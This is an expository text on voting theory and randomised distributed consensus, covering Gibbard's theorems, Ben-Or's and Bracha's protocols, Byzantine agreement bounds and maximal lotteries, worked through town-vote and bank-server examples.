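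Changing the form of the ballot doesn't avoid a dictator. Suppose that some procedure is straightforward. An official could ask all residents for their rankings and then play each one's dominant strategy for them. This is a voting rule in which nobody gains by giving a false ranking, because the official would then play a strategy that served them no better. *Mechanism Design* calls this the revelation principle. Every outcome of the original procedure remains possible, since players who all like an outcome best can switch to their dominant strategies one at a time without losing it. The Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem therefore implies that the official's voting rule has a dictator.

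This dictator also controls the original procedure. Suppose resident 3 is the dictator and plays the dominant strategy for a ranking with the pool first, but the others' moves lead to the park. If the others all liked the park best, they could switch to their dominant strategies one at a time and the outcome would still be the park. The park would then win the official's vote even though the dictator ranks the pool first, which is impossible.

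### What the assumptions do

The theorem needs three possible outcomes because the proof uses the library to keep the park from winning while residents 4 and 5 withdraw their support from the pool. With only the pool and the park, the park could win at that point, and under majority rule it would.

The proof also depends on the rule accepting every ranking. Gitmez observes that impossibility proofs tend to rely on the question, "But what happens when people have these preferences?" Suppose the three projects differed only in cost, and every resident had an ideal cost and liked a project less the further its cost rose above or fell below that ideal. Nobody would rank the middle-priced project last, so the town's ballots, in which each project is ranked last by somebody, could not occur. Under such single-peaked preferences, a strategy-proof rule need not have a dictator.

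If voters can be indifferent, the theorem still holds, but a dictator may have several favourites. The winner must be one of them, and the other voters' ballots may determine which. A rule with a dictator is therefore not always strategy-proof. If the dictator likes all three projects equally and the other voters choose by plurality rule, those voters can sometimes gain by misreporting, as in an ordinary plurality vote.

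*Barriers to Manipulation in Voting* states the theorem for "resolute" rules, which always return a single winner. If a rule could declare a tie between the library and the pool, we could not tell from a resident's ranking whether they would prefer that tie or a clear win for the park, so strategy-proofness would need a new definition.

Strategy-proofness is the most demanding assumption, because a rule violates it if a voter can gain by lying in even one profile. The theorem does not show how often such profiles occur under a rule without a dictator.

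Finally, the ballots alone must determine the winner. The proof relies on this when it raises the park on one ballot at a time, because a single winner has to change at one particular voter. Under random dictatorship, each resident who moves the park to the top shifts 1/5 of the probability from the pool to the park. The pool's chance of winning falls from 1 to 0 in five equal steps, so no single resident is pivotal. Gibbard's 1977 theorem determines which decision schemes can use chance in this way and remain strategy-proof.

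## How does coin flipping make agreement possible, and what does it cost?

Within a year of the FLP theorem, Michael Ben-Or's *Another Advantage of Free Choice* presented a protocol that gets around the theorem by letting processes flip coins. The protocol works even against a scheduler that can see everything about the system except the results of future flips, and many later randomised protocols keep its structure.

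### Ben-Or's protocol

The version for crash faults requires n to be greater than 2t. Each process has a preference, 0 or 1, which starts out as its input. The processes go through numbered rounds, and in each round a process takes three steps:

1. It sends its preference to every process, including itself. This is its vote.
2. It waits for n − t votes. If more than n/2 of them are for the same value v, it sends everyone the message "ratify v". Otherwise it sends everyone a blank message.
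3. It waits for n − t of these second messages. If at least one of them ratifies v, it adopts v as its preference. If more than t of them ratify v, it also decides v. If all are blank, it flips a fair coin and adopts the result.

A process never waits for more than n − t messages, because the other t processes may have crashed. Each message carries its round number, so a process can save messages that arrive early and ignore those that arrive late.

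Two processes can't ratify different values in the same round. Each value would need votes from more than half of all processes, so some process would have to vote for both, which doesn't happen when processes fail only by crashing.

Suppose a process decides v after receiving at least t + 1 ratifications of v. Every other process that finishes the round has heard from all but at most t processes, so it has received at least one of those ratifications and adopts v. In the next round everyone votes v. Each process receives n − t votes for v, which is more than n/2, so everyone ratifies v. Each process then receives n − t ratifications, which is more than t, and decides v, which proves agreement. Validity holds by the same argument, because if all inputs are v, everyone votes v in the first round and decides v at its end.

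The coins play no part in this argument, so agreement and validity hold in every run, however the flips turn out.

No protocol can guarantee agreement when n is at most 2t, even with coins. The scheduler could split the processes into two halves and delay all messages between them. Each half has at most t members, so each must be able to decide without the other. If one half starts with 0 and the other with 1, they decide differently.

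### Three servers and a coin

In the bank example, there are three servers and t = 1. A and B want to commit (1), and C wants to abort (0). Each server waits for two votes and ratifies a value only if both votes are for it. If the scheduler delivers one vote for 1 and one for 0 to every server, all three send blank messages and then flip coins.

The three coins match in two of their eight possible combinations, so with probability 1/4 the servers enter the next round with the same preference and decide. Otherwise their preferences are mixed again, and the scheduler can delay the decision again. It succeeds twenty times in a row with probability (3/4)^20, or about 0.3 percent. Under this schedule the servers take five rounds on average.

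Suppose we replace the coin with a fixed default, so that a server that receives only blank messages adopts 0. The scheduler can then deliver the messages like this:

| Server | Preference | Votes received | Message sent | Second messages received | New preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 from A, 1 from B | ratify 1 | ratify 1 from A, blank from B | 1 |
| B | 1 | 1 from B, 0 from C | blank | ratify 1 from A, blank from B | 1 |
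| C | 0 | 0 from C, 1 from A | blank | blank from B, blank from C | 0, by default |

A and B each see one ratification but need two to decide. The preferences at the end of the round are the same as at the start, so the scheduler can repeat the schedule forever. No server crashes, and every message arrives, though some arrive too late to count. Letting C keep its own preference doesn't help, because the scheduler can then show every server one vote of each kind, so they all send blanks and keep their preferences. By the FLP theorem, any other deterministic substitute for the coin would also have some endless run.

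With the coin restored, the schedule in the table works poorly for the scheduler, because C gets a 1 half the time, and then all three servers agree.

### Termination against every scheduler

The example covers one schedule, but a proof of termination has to cover them all. Aspnes explains that the proof is easy if the scheduler can't read messages, because whichever value some processes have adopted, everyone else's coins match it with positive probability. A scheduler that sees everything can keep the processes at different stages, so that some of them flip before it is settled which value the others can ratify, and then react to those flips.

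A full proof for this case appeared in a journal only in 2012, in Aguilera and Toueg's *The correctness proof of Ben-Or's randomized consensus algorithm*. They look at two consecutive rounds, k and k + 1, and show that whatever the scheduler does, some coin results leave every process with the same preference.

A value leads in a round if more than half of all processes have started the round with it as their preference. Only a leading value can get enough votes for any process to ratify it. When the first process collects its n − t second messages in round k, no process has yet flipped a coin in that round.

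If a value v already leads at this moment, the lucky outcome is for every coin to come up v. Each process then finishes the round with v, either because it received a ratification or because its coin came up v.

If no value leads yet, suppose the coins come up 0 until the corresponding moment in round k + 1. By then more than half of the processes have started that round. If 0 leads among them, it is the only value any process can ratify in round k + 1, and if the remaining coins also come up 0, every process ends up with 0.

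If 0 doesn't lead, some process started round k + 1 with a 1. All the coins so far came up 0, so this process received a ratification of 1 in round k, which rules out any ratification of 0 in that round. If all coins come up 1 from now on, every process that still has to finish round k will finish it with a 1, so 0 can never lead in round k + 1. No process can then ratify 0 in that round, and every process ends up with 1.

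The processes flip at most 2n coins in the two rounds, so the lucky results occur with probability at least 1/2^(2n), whatever happened before. For three servers this is 1/64. As these pairs of rounds repeat, the chance that the processes are still undecided approaches zero, so they terminate with probability 1. The same calculation gives an upper bound on the expected number of rounds, but that bound grows like 4^n.

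### Byzantine processes

Byzantine processes can vote both ways and send false ratifications, so Ben-Or raises the thresholds. A process now ratifies v only if it receives more than (n + t)/2 votes for v, adopts v if it receives at least t + 1 ratifications of v, and decides v if it receives more than (n + t)/2 of them. This works if n is greater than 5t.

With six servers, one of them Byzantine, each correct server waits for five messages. It ratifies a value after receiving four votes for it, adopts the value after receiving two ratifications, and decides on it after receiving four. Any two sets of four servers share at least two members, at least one of which is correct, so two correct servers can't ratify different values. If a server decides v on four ratifications, at least three came from correct servers. Every other correct server misses at most one of those three, so it receives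 at least two and adopts v. In the next round all five correct servers vote v. Each receives at least four of these votes, which is enough to ratify v and then to decide.

With five servers, a server would wait for four messages, one of which might be false. It could count on only three votes for v, but the threshold would still be four.

Ben-Or did not know whether a protocol could do better. Gabriel Bracha soon showed that n greater than 3t is enough. Huang, Pettie and Zhu (2022), in *Byzantine Agreement with Optimal Resilience via Statistical Fraud Detection*, describe the two mechanisms that Bracha added:

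- Reliable broadcast: processes relay a message among themselves before accepting it. If the sender is correct, every correct process accepts its message. If the sender is Byzantine, either all correct processes accept the same message or none accepts anything.
- Validation: a process takes a message into account only if it has already accepted other messages that would have led a correct sender to send it. If a server ratifies 1, for example, there must be votes that justify this.

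Decentralized Thoughts' *Living with Asynchrony* (2020) ranks reliable broadcast among the most important building blocks for asynchronous protocols that tolerate Byzantine faults. Reliable broadcast prevents a Byzantine process from telling different processes different things, and validation prevents it from breaking the protocol's rules. The process can still lie about its coin flips, because either result is allowed and no other process sees the flip. Huang and colleagues therefore treat a Byzantine process as one that follows the protocol but chooses the results of its own flips.

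### The price of private coins

Suppose 100 processes run the crash protocol and all of them flip in the same round. They are certain to decide in the next round if v has enough votes to keep a majority of more than 50 even after the scheduler withholds t votes from each process. That takes at least 51 + t matching coins:

| Crashes tolerated (t) | Matching coins needed | Probability |
|---|---|---|
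| 5 | 56 | 27 percent |
| 10 | 61 | 3.5 percent |
| 25 | 76 | 1 in 5.5 million |
| 49 | 100 | 1 in 6 × 10^29 |

The number of heads in n flips typically differs from n/2 by about √n/2, which is 5 for 100 coins. If t is on the order of √n, the flips often produce a large enough majority by chance, and Ben-Or shows that the expected number of rounds is then constant. If t is a fixed fraction of n, the required majority is so large that its probability shrinks exponentially as n grows, so the expected time of both Ben-Or's and Bracha's protocols is exponential in n.

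Lewko (2011), in *The Contest Between Simplicity and Efficiency in Asynchronous Byzantine Agreement*, proved that an adversary who sees all messages can force any protocol of the same simple kind to take exponential time if t is a fixed fraction of n. In these protocols, all processes follow the same program, a process ignores who sent which message, and each random choice is among a fixed number of options. A faster protocol must therefore give processes different roles, keep track of who sent what, or break the symmetry in some other way.

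Lewko and Lewko (2013), in *On the Complexity of Asynchronous Agreement Against Powerful Adversaries*, proved an exponential bound without the symmetry condition, for protocols that are essentially always correct and always terminate. However, their adversary is stronger because it can also erase some processes' memories.

### A coin that everyone sees

The delay comes from waiting for many separate coins to match. Also in 1983, Michael Rabin proposed using a common coin, which shows every process the same value. At the end of a round, some processes may have adopted a value v, while the rest take the coin's value. With probability 1/2 the coin also shows v, and then all processes have the same preference and decide in the next round. If no process has adopted a value, they all take the coin's. The expected number of rounds is therefore a small constant for any n. This still works if processes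 sometimes see different coin values, as long as there is a fixed positive probability that they all see 0 and a fixed positive probability that they all see 1.

This reasoning assumes that v is settled before anyone sees the coin. Aguilera and Toueg prove that putting a perfect common coin into Ben-Or's crash protocol can stop it from terminating when t is at least n/3. With three servers, the scheduler delays one at the end of the previous round, while it can still make that server adopt either value. The other two start the new round with opposite preferences, and one of them reveals the coin, say 0. The scheduler then gives the late server a 1, so two of the three servers prefer 1. By choosing which messages to deliver, it can again send two servers into the next round with opposite preferences while the third's value is still open. If the servers start with 0, 1 and 1, the scheduler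 can repeat this forever with probability at least 1/2. Private coins prevent this because a server that flips late may get a different result from the one the scheduler has already seen. The common-coin version does terminate if t is below n/3.

Rabin's protocol tolerated fewer than n/4 Byzantine processes and relied on a trusted party outside the network to supply the coins. In *An Optimal Probabilistic Protocol for Synchronous Byzantine Agreement*, Feldman and Micali (1997) removed the trusted party by having the processes produce the coin themselves through secret sharing, in a synchronous network with a private line between each pair of processes. Their protocol tolerates fewer than n/3 Byzantine processes and still takes a constant expected number of rounds. They call it "always correct and probably fast". In 1993, Ran Canetti and Tal Rabin achieved constant expected time for asynchronous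 networks with private channels.

Even fast agreement can require many messages. *From Few to Many Faults* (2025) proves that any asynchronous Byzantine agreement protocol that terminates with probability 1 needs on the order of t² messages in expectation in the worst case, even if no process turns out to be Byzantine.

### When the adversary sees everything

In the full-information model, the adversary can read every message and every process's state and has unlimited computing power, so neither private channels nor cryptography can hide anything from it. It still can't predict future coin flips. An adaptive adversary can also wait to see how a run develops before choosing which processes to corrupt.

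For about 25 years, the best known protocols for the asynchronous version of this model took exponential time. Bruce Kapron and colleagues then found one whose time grows only as a power of log n. It reduces the problem to small groups of processes, so an adversary that could choose its targets during the run could corrupt a whole group. The protocol therefore requires the adversary to choose which processes to corrupt in advance, and even then it has a small chance of failing.

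The known protocols that terminate with probability 1 against an adaptive adversary are listed below. One unit of time is the longest message delay, and the powers of n omit logarithmic factors.

| Protocol | Byzantine processes tolerated | Expected time |
|---|---|---|
| Ben-Or | fewer than n/5 | exponential |
| Bracha | fewer than n/3 | exponential |
| King and Saia, with exponential local computation | fewer than n/400 | n^2.5 |
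| King and Saia, with polynomial local computation | fewer than n/870,000,000 | n^3 |
| Huang and colleagues, earlier protocol | fewer than n/4 | n^4, if t stays a fixed fraction below n/4 |
| Huang and colleagues, later protocol | fewer than n/3 | n^4 to n^12 |

King and Saia's protocol with polynomial computation needs more than 870 million processes to tolerate a single Byzantine one, so it is only of theoretical interest. The range in the last row depends on how close t is to n/3. Huang and colleagues prove a bound of about n^12 for n = 3t + 1.

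The last four protocols keep Bracha's framework but use the majority of many flips as a common coin. Byzantine processes can spoil this coin by choosing flips that cancel out the honest ones, but doing so repeatedly leaves a public record of flips that fair coins would be very unlikely to produce. Huang and colleagues' protocol statistically tests each process's record and gives suspicious processes less weight in later flips. Some honest processes also lose weight through bad luck, but among any n − t participants the honest ones always keep more weight than the Byzantine ones. Once the Byzantine processes have no weight left, the scheduler alone can't control the coin, and agreement soon follows.

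No one yet knows how much faster such protocols could be. Hagit Attiya and Keren Censor-Hillel proved that the time must grow at least in proportion to n, and Efron (2026), in *Settling The Round Complexity of Byzantine Agreement Against a Full-Information, Adaptive Adversary*, still cites this as the best known lower bound.

### What chance adds in synchronous networks

Synchronous agreement is possible without coins in t + 1 rounds, so the only benefit randomness can add there is speed. A randomised protocol can still be guaranteed to terminate. Aspnes mentions a technique by Oded Goldreich and Erez Petrank in which, if the randomised protocol takes too long, the processes switch to a slower one that is guaranteed to finish. The FLP theorem rules out such a fallback in an asynchronous network.

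How much time the coins save depends on the adversary. These are the best known results for Byzantine faults:

| Adversary | Number of rounds |
|---|---|
| Any, with a deterministic protocol | t + 1 |
| Cannot read private messages | constant |
| Sees everything, but chooses the faulty processes in advance | order of log n |
| Sees everything and chooses them during the run | order of t² log n/n or t/log n, whichever is smaller |

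A protocol that takes a constant number of rounds on average can still often need more than one. According to *On the Round Complexity of Randomized Byzantine Agreement* (2019), a protocol that almost never errs and tolerates faults in at least a quarter of the parties has at most about a 1/2 chance of stopping after one round.

Ben-Or, Pavlov and Vaikuntanathan proved the log n result in *Byzantine Agreement in the Full-Information Model in O(log n) Rounds*. Their protocol tolerates any fixed fraction of faults below 1/4. Goldwasser, Pavlov and Vaikuntanathan later raised the limit to 1/3.

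Against an adaptive adversary, the best protocol for forty years was Benny Chor and Brian Coan's, which takes about t/log n rounds. *Improved Byzantine Agreement under an Adaptive Adversary* (Dufoulon and Pandurangan, 2025) presents a protocol that takes fewer rounds when t is smaller. For example, if t is n^0.75, it takes on the order of √n log n rounds, compared with n^0.75/log n for Chor and Coan's.

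Efron has since proved that at least on the order of t²/(n log n) rounds are necessary. Fixing all coin results makes a randomised protocol deterministic, and some pattern of at most one crash per round then keeps it undecided for R rounds. There are only about n^R such patterns, up to a constant factor in the exponent, so at least one of them must work for roughly 1/n^R of all coin results.

That is a rare event, but Efron shows that an adaptive adversary can make an event of probability p happen by corrupting about √(n log(1/p)) processes, steering the run towards it as the flips come in. For p = 1/n^R, this takes about √(nR log n) corruptions, so t corruptions are enough for R up to about t²/(n log n).

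If t is a fixed fraction of n, this lower bound and Chor and Coan's upper bound are both of order n/log n. Against the strongest adversary, randomized synchronous protocols are therefore faster than deterministic ones by only a logarithmic factor.

### When a third of the processes may be Byzantine

Even with coin flipping, n must be greater than 3t. Bracha and Toueg prove in *Asynchronous Consensus and Broadcast Protocols* that an asynchronous protocol needs more than two thirds of the processes to be correct, even if it only has to terminate with probability 1.

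The bank's three servers show why. Let A start with 0 and B with 1, and let C be Byzantine. The scheduler delays all messages between A and B. C behaves towards A like a correct server with input 0, and towards B like one with input 1. A can't distinguish this from a run in which B has crashed and both correct servers have input 0, so A must decide 0 with probability 1. By the same reasoning, B decides 1. Digital signatures wouldn't help, because C doesn't need to forge anything.

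In a synchronous network without signatures, A and B would hear from each other in time, and coins can then make agreement likely but not certain. *On the Improbability of Reaching Byzantine Agreements* (Graham and Yao, 1989) cites an unpublished proof by Anna Karlin and Yao that no protocol can guarantee agreement with probability above 2/3 if t is at least n/3. For three processes with one traitor, some protocol achieves exactly 2/3.

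That result assumes that traitors choose their messages before seeing what the others send in the same round. Graham and Yao let traitors see those messages first. In their version of the problem, a commander sends an order, 0 or 1, to two generals, A and B. The loyal participants must all settle on the same value, and it must be the commander's if the commander is loyal.

In their protocol, A follows the order it received with probability p and otherwise does the opposite. A then tells B which value it chose. If this matches B's own order, B follows it. If it doesn't, B keeps to its own order with probability p and otherwise switches to A's value. The traitor can attack in three ways:

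| Traitor | What goes wrong | Probability of success |
|---|---|---|
| A | A contradicts the order that B received | p |
| B | A may depart from the commander's order | p |
| Commander | A and B receive opposite orders | 1 − p² |

If the commander is the traitor, the protocol fails only if A and B both keep to their conflicting orders, which happens with probability p². A larger p helps against a traitorous general but hurts against a traitorous commander. The best choice makes the two probabilities of success equal, p = 1 − p², which gives p = (√5 − 1)/2, or about 0.618, the reciprocal of the golden ratio. Graham and Yao prove that no protocol does better, however many rounds it takes.

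The protocol also fails 38 percent of the time when all three participants are loyal, because A still departs from the order with probability 1 − p. Always following orders would avoid this, but a traitorous commander could then make the protocol fail every time.

The odds of success get worse with more participants and a large majority of traitors. For a simplified version in which each general broadcasts a single bit, Graham and Yao derive a bound that puts the probability of success below one half when traitors make up more than about 72 percent of a large group.

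## What does a lottery buy in strategy-proof voting, and what does it not buy?

Many elections break ties by chance, but that alone doesn't make a rule strategy-proof. In the town's plurality vote, the park and the library tie with two first places each. Suppose a coin toss replaces the alphabetical tie-break. The fifth resident ranks the pool first, the park second and the library last. If this resident votes honestly, the park and the library are equally likely to win. By putting the park first instead, the resident can make it win for certain.

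Gibbard's 1977 paper determines how large a part chance must play before lies of this kind stop helping the voter. It defines strategy-proofness in terms of expected utility. *Weak Strategyproofness in Randomized Social Choice* (Brandt and Lederer, 2024) gives an equivalent test, stochastic dominance, that needs no utilities. An honest ballot must give the voter's first choice at least as much probability as any false ballot would, and the same must hold for the top two together, the top three, and so on down the ranking. The coin toss fails this test because the fifth resident's top two, the pool and the park, have a combined probability of 1/2 after an honest ballot and 1 after the false one.

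### Three schemes that pass

Gibbard's first example is random dictatorship, which draws one ballot at random and elects its first choice. A voter's ballot matters only if it is drawn, so putting anything but the true favourite first can only hurt the voter.

The second scheme draws two alternatives at random and uses the ballots to hold a majority vote between them. A false ballot can change the result only if it reverses the voter's true order of those two, and then it can only help the one the voter likes less.

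The third scheme tosses a coin to choose between the other two. An honest ballot is best whichever way the coin lands, so it is also best before the toss. The same reasoning applies to any lottery that chooses among strategy-proof schemes with fixed probabilities.

On the town's original ballots, the three schemes give these lotteries:

| Scheme | Park | Library | Pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random dictatorship | 2/5 | 2/5 | 1/5 |
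| Majority vote on a random pair | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Coin toss between the two | 11/30 | 11/30 | 8/30 |

If the fifth resident now puts the park first, random dictatorship gives the park a 3/5 chance, the library 2/5 and the pool none. The resident wanted to keep out the library, but the lie leaves the library's chance unchanged and only moves a 1/5 chance from the pool to the park.

A lottery can make the Borda count strategy-proof in the same way. Suppose each alternative wins with a probability proportional to its Borda score. In the earlier example, a library supporter's false ballot changed the scores of library, park and pool from 7, 8 and 0 to 7, 7 and 1, which won the count for the library. Under the lottery, the library's chance stays at 7/15, and the false ballot moves a 1/15 chance from the park to the pool, which this voter likes even less.

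With three alternatives, this lottery amounts to drawing a ballot and electing its first choice with probability 2/3 and its second with probability 1/3. The economist Richard Zeckhauser described such extensions of random dictatorship in 1973 and concluded that only variants of random dictatorship elicit honest rankings. Gibbard points out that majority vote on a random pair is a counterexample, if "variants" means extensions of this type.

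### Gibbard's theorem

Gibbard calls a scheme unilateral if only one voter's ballot can affect the lottery, and duple if only two fixed alternatives can ever win. He proved that every strategy-proof decision scheme is a probability mixture of unilateral and duple schemes. Any such scheme works as if it first drew a voter or a pair of alternatives, with probabilities fixed in advance, and then ignored either all other ballots or all other alternatives. This rules out the more appealing idea of using the ballots to find a few good alternatives and choosing among those by lot.

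The proof looks at what happens when a voter swaps two neighbouring alternatives on a ballot. It uses two conditions, here in a form equivalent to Gibbard's definitions:

- Localized: the swap can move probability only between the two alternatives involved.
- Nonperverse: the alternative that moves up never loses probability.

A scheme is strategy-proof if and only if it meets both conditions. A voter can turn an honest ballot into any false one by a series of swaps, each raising an alternative above one the voter truly prefers. The two conditions are sufficient because they ensure that each swap either changes nothing or moves probability from a better alternative to a worse one.

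The conditions are also necessary. If a scheme is localized but perverse, a voter who prefers x to y can sometimes move probability from y to x by lifting y past x on the ballot, and so benefits from lying. If a scheme isn't localized, a voter can sometimes raise the combined probability of their top few alternatives by reordering the ballot without moving anything into or out of that group. A voter benefits from this if they like everything in the group almost equally and care little for anything outside it.

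When voter k swaps x and y, the amount of probability that moves depends only on k's own ballot and on how the other voters order x and y. To see why, suppose another voter swaps a different pair. At least one of x and y, say y, is not in that pair, so the other voter's swap doesn't change y's probability, whether or not k has swapped x and y. k's swap therefore adds the same amount to y as before. Gibbard also shows that the two influences add up.

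This lets Gibbard split the scheme into parts. For each voter, he isolates the probability that their ballot guarantees to an alternative no matter how the others vote. The unilateral schemes consist of these portions and any probability an alternative receives even if everyone ranks it last. The remaining probability depends only on how voters order the alternatives within each pair, so it splits into duple schemes.

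We can check this on the coin-toss scheme. Each resident's ballot guarantees its first choice 1/10 of the probability, however the others vote, because the coin selects random dictatorship with probability 1/2 and the draw then picks that ballot with probability 1/5. The five ballots together account for half of the probability, and the majority votes on the three pairs account for the rest.

The Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem follows as a special case. If a rule is deterministic, every component of the mixture must elect the same winner for any given set of ballots, so the rule itself is either unilateral or duple. A deterministic, strategy-proof unilateral rule must give the one voter whose ballot counts their favourite among the possible outcomes.

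### Pareto optimality and the return of the dictator

The majority vote on a random pair can elect an option that every voter ranks below another. If all five residents rank the library first, the park second and the pool third, the park still wins with probability 1/3, the chance that the draw leaves out the library. The Borda lottery elects the park with the same probability. Both schemes therefore violate Pareto optimality, which requires the park to have probability 0 here.

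Gibbard credits Hugo Sonnenschein with observing that, with at least three alternatives, Pareto optimality leaves only mixtures of dictatorships. A duple component for the park and the pool would elect one of them even if everyone preferred the library to both, so the mixture can't contain any duple components. Suppose resident 3 controls a unilateral component and prefers the park to the pool. If everyone else did too, Pareto optimality would rule out the pool. The component ignores everyone else's rankings, so it can't elect the pool whether or not they agree. The same holds for any other pair, so the component always elects resident 3's first choice.

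If the scheme must also be anonymous, the result is random dictatorship, in which each of n voters has a 1/n chance of being the dictator. The lottery therefore treats voters equally, whereas a deterministic strategy-proof rule with three possible outcomes gives all power to one person. But the voter drawn is still a dictator, and only that voter's first choice counts.

Suppose 100 voters choose among alternatives a, b and c:

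| Voters | First choice (utility 1) | Second choice (utility 0.9) | Third choice (utility 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51 | a | c | b |
| 49 | b | c | a |

Random dictatorship elects a with probability 0.51 and b with probability 0.49. It never elects c, because nobody ranks c first. The expected utility is 0.51 for each voter in the first group and 0.49 for each in the second. If c won for certain, all 100 voters would have a utility of 0.9. Before the draw, every voter would therefore prefer a certain win for c to the lottery.

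A lottery is Pareto optimal *ex ante* (before the draw) if no other lottery gives every voter a higher expected utility. Random dictatorship is Pareto optimal only in the earlier, *ex post* sense. Gibbard proves that a strategy-proof scheme with at least three alternatives can guarantee *ex ante* Pareto optimality only if it has a fixed dictator rather than a randomly chosen one.

The example shows why. The ballots show that c is everyone's second choice, but not how much they value it. If c is worth more than 1/2 to everyone, any lottery that includes both a and b is wasteful, because moving equal amounts of probability from a and b to c would benefit all voters. If c is worth less than 1/2 to everyone, any lottery that includes c is wasteful, because splitting c's probability equally between a and b would benefit all voters. The ballots are the same in both cases, so the only lotteries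 that are never wasteful are a for certain and b for certain. Each of these gives one group its first choice and the other its last.

Asking voters for more than a ranking may not solve the problem. Zeckhauser's 1973 paper, which isn't limited to ranked ballots, concludes that no system relying on self-interested voters can guarantee results that are *ex ante* Pareto optimal and free of a certain type of dictatorship. With two voters, the condition against dictatorship forbids any result that one voter ranks first and the other ranks last. Gibbard notes that this condition is much more demanding than ruling out a dictator.

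Gibbard calls any mixture of unilateral and duple schemes "grossly defective" as a way for a community to decide. The theorem fails if voters can express indifference. For example, a dictator who likes several alternatives equally may leave the choice among them to a second voter, whom Gibbard calls the "prime henchman". This system is strategy-proof, but it isn't a mixture of unilateral and duple schemes. However, any strategy-proof system must still coincide with such a mixture when nobody is indifferent, and Gibbard considers that a serious enough defect to leave his verdict unchanged.

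Strategy-proof schemes also do poorly by the standard of majority rule. A Condorcet winner is an alternative that beats every other in a pairwise majority vote. If three voters each have a different favourite but all rank c second, c beats each favourite by two to one, but random dictatorship never chooses it. *Relaxed Notions of Condorcet-Consistency and Efficiency for Strategyproof Social Decision Schemes* (2022) measures schemes by the probability they guarantee to a Condorcet winner. With m alternatives and an odd number of voters, a majority vote between two randomly drawn alternatives guarantees 2/m, the chance that the Condorcet winner is drawn. According to Brandt and Lederer, no strategy-proof scheme can guarantee more, so the best possible guarantee with ten alternatives is one chance in five.

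### A weaker definition of strategy-proofness

These results depend on Gibbard's strict definition, under which a lie succeeds if it raises the voter's expected utility for even one set of utilities that fits their true ranking. Brandt and Lederer study weak strategy-proofness, under which a lie succeeds only if it raises expected utility for every such set.

Suppose the town elects each project with a probability proportional to the square of its number of first places. The fifth resident's choice is then between these lotteries:

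| Fifth resident's ballot | Pool | Park | Library |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 1/9 | 4/9 | 4/9 |
| Park first | 0 | 9/13 | 4/13 |

The lie makes the library less likely to win but removes any chance of getting the pool. If this resident values the pool at 1, the library at 0 and the park at u, the honest ballot has an expected value of 1/9 + 4u/9 and the lie has an expected value of 9u/13. The lie is better for the resident if u is above 13/29, or about 0.45, so the scheme fails Gibbard's test. The lie doesn't help residents who value the park less than that, so it doesn't count as a success under the weak definition.

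Brandt and Lederer prove that a large class of such schemes, which turn scores into probabilities, is weakly strategy-proof. If a lie raises the total of all scores, the voter's true first choice loses probability because the lie can't raise its score. This hurts a voter who cares about little else. If a lie lowers the total, the voter's last choice gains probability, which hurts a voter who mainly wants to avoid it. If the total stays the same but the lottery changes, the highest-ranked alternative whose score changes must lose probability. So for every lie, there are some utilities for which it doesn't benefit the voter.

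This class contains schemes that come arbitrarily close to plurality rule or Copeland's rule. It also contains the "Condorcet rule", which elects the Condorcet winner if there is one and otherwise gives every alternative the same chance. Neither these close approximations nor the Condorcet rule is possible under Gibbard's definition.

The weak definition can offer little protection. If the town raises the number of first places to the tenth power instead of squaring it, the result is almost plurality rule, and the fifth resident gains by lying whenever the park's utility exceeds about 0.001. The scheme still meets the definition because lying doesn't help someone with the same ranking whose utility for the park is below that threshold, but in practice nearly everyone with this ranking would have a reason to lie.

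The weak definition also has impossibility results. Brandt and Lederer conjecture that no weakly strategy-proof scheme is both Pareto optimal and certain to elect a Condorcet winner. They prove this for schemes that give equal probability to every alternative the scheme might elect, when there are at least five alternatives and the number of voters is odd and at least five.

An earlier theorem by Florian Brandl and colleagues covers voters who may be indifferent between alternatives. It shows that with at least four voters and four alternatives, no anonymous, neutral and weakly strategy-proof scheme can always avoid choosing a lottery when another would be better for some voters and worse for none, whatever utilities fit the ballots. A computer produced the original proof, which used 47 profiles. Brandt and Lederer's version uses 13 and takes less than two pages.

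### Maximal lotteries

Another response is to give up strategy-proofness and choose the project by a maximal lottery, which is an optimal random strategy for the following game. Two parties each nominate a project, and the first party's payoff is its project's majority margin, the number of voters who prefer it minus the number who prefer the other party's project. If the first party nominates by maximal lottery, its expected margin is never negative, whatever the other party nominates.

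On the town's original ballots, the park beats the library by a margin of 1, the library beats the pool by 3, and the pool beats the park by 1. The maximal lottery gives the park 3/5 and the library and the pool 1/5 each. Its expected margin against the library, for instance, is 3/5 × 1 + 1/5 × (−3) = 0. John von Neumann's minimax theorem guarantees that a maximal lottery exists, and with an odd number of voters there is only one.

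Brandl, Brandt and Seedig (2015), in *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice*, characterised maximal lotteries by two consistency conditions. Brandl and Brandt (2026), in *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice Revisited*, carried the result over to the usual model with a finite number of voters. Apart from some technical requirements, the conditions are these:

- Population-consistency: if two groups of voters would each choose the same lottery, so do both groups together.
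- Composition-consistency: if several alternatives are so similar that every voter ranks them next to each other, they share the probability that one of them would have had alone, and they divide it as a separate vote among them would.

Suppose the town has two designs for the park, and every resident ranks them next to each other. Maximal lotteries still give the park a total probability of 3/5, all of it on the design that most residents prefer. Random dictatorship satisfies only population-consistency. If the draw picks a park supporter, that person's favorite design is chosen, even if most residents prefer the other one.

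Brandl and Brandt also prove that no deterministic rule meets both conditions, even if the rule may declare ties and the second condition no longer restricts how similar alternatives divide their share. Randomness therefore makes it possible to combine properties that are unrelated to honest voting.

Maximal lotteries always elect a Condorcet winner if one exists. *Welfare Maximization Entices Participation* (2015) shows that no group of voters can make each member better off, in the sense of stochastic dominance, by abstaining. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025), by Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, proposes using maximal lotteries to combine human preferences when training language models.

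Lying can still pay. Take one of the two residents who rank the library first, the pool second and the park last, and suppose this resident swaps the library and the pool:

| Ballot | Library | Pool | Park |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 1/5 | 1/5 | 3/5 |
| Pool first | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |

Ranking the library lower makes it more likely to win. On the honest ballots, the library beats the pool by 3, so the lottery needs a lot of weight on the park, which beats the library, to balance the game. The lie cuts that margin to 1, so the lottery needs less weight on the park. The resident gains from the lie whatever their utilities are, so maximal lotteries fail even the weak definition of strategy-proofness.

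Assuming that voters prefer whichever lottery is more likely to produce the better result doesn't help either. Brandt, Lederer and Suksompong (2022) prove in *Incentives in Social Decision Schemes with Pairwise Comparison Preferences* that, under this assumption, no scheme that always elects a Condorcet winner is strategy-proof when there are four or more alternatives.

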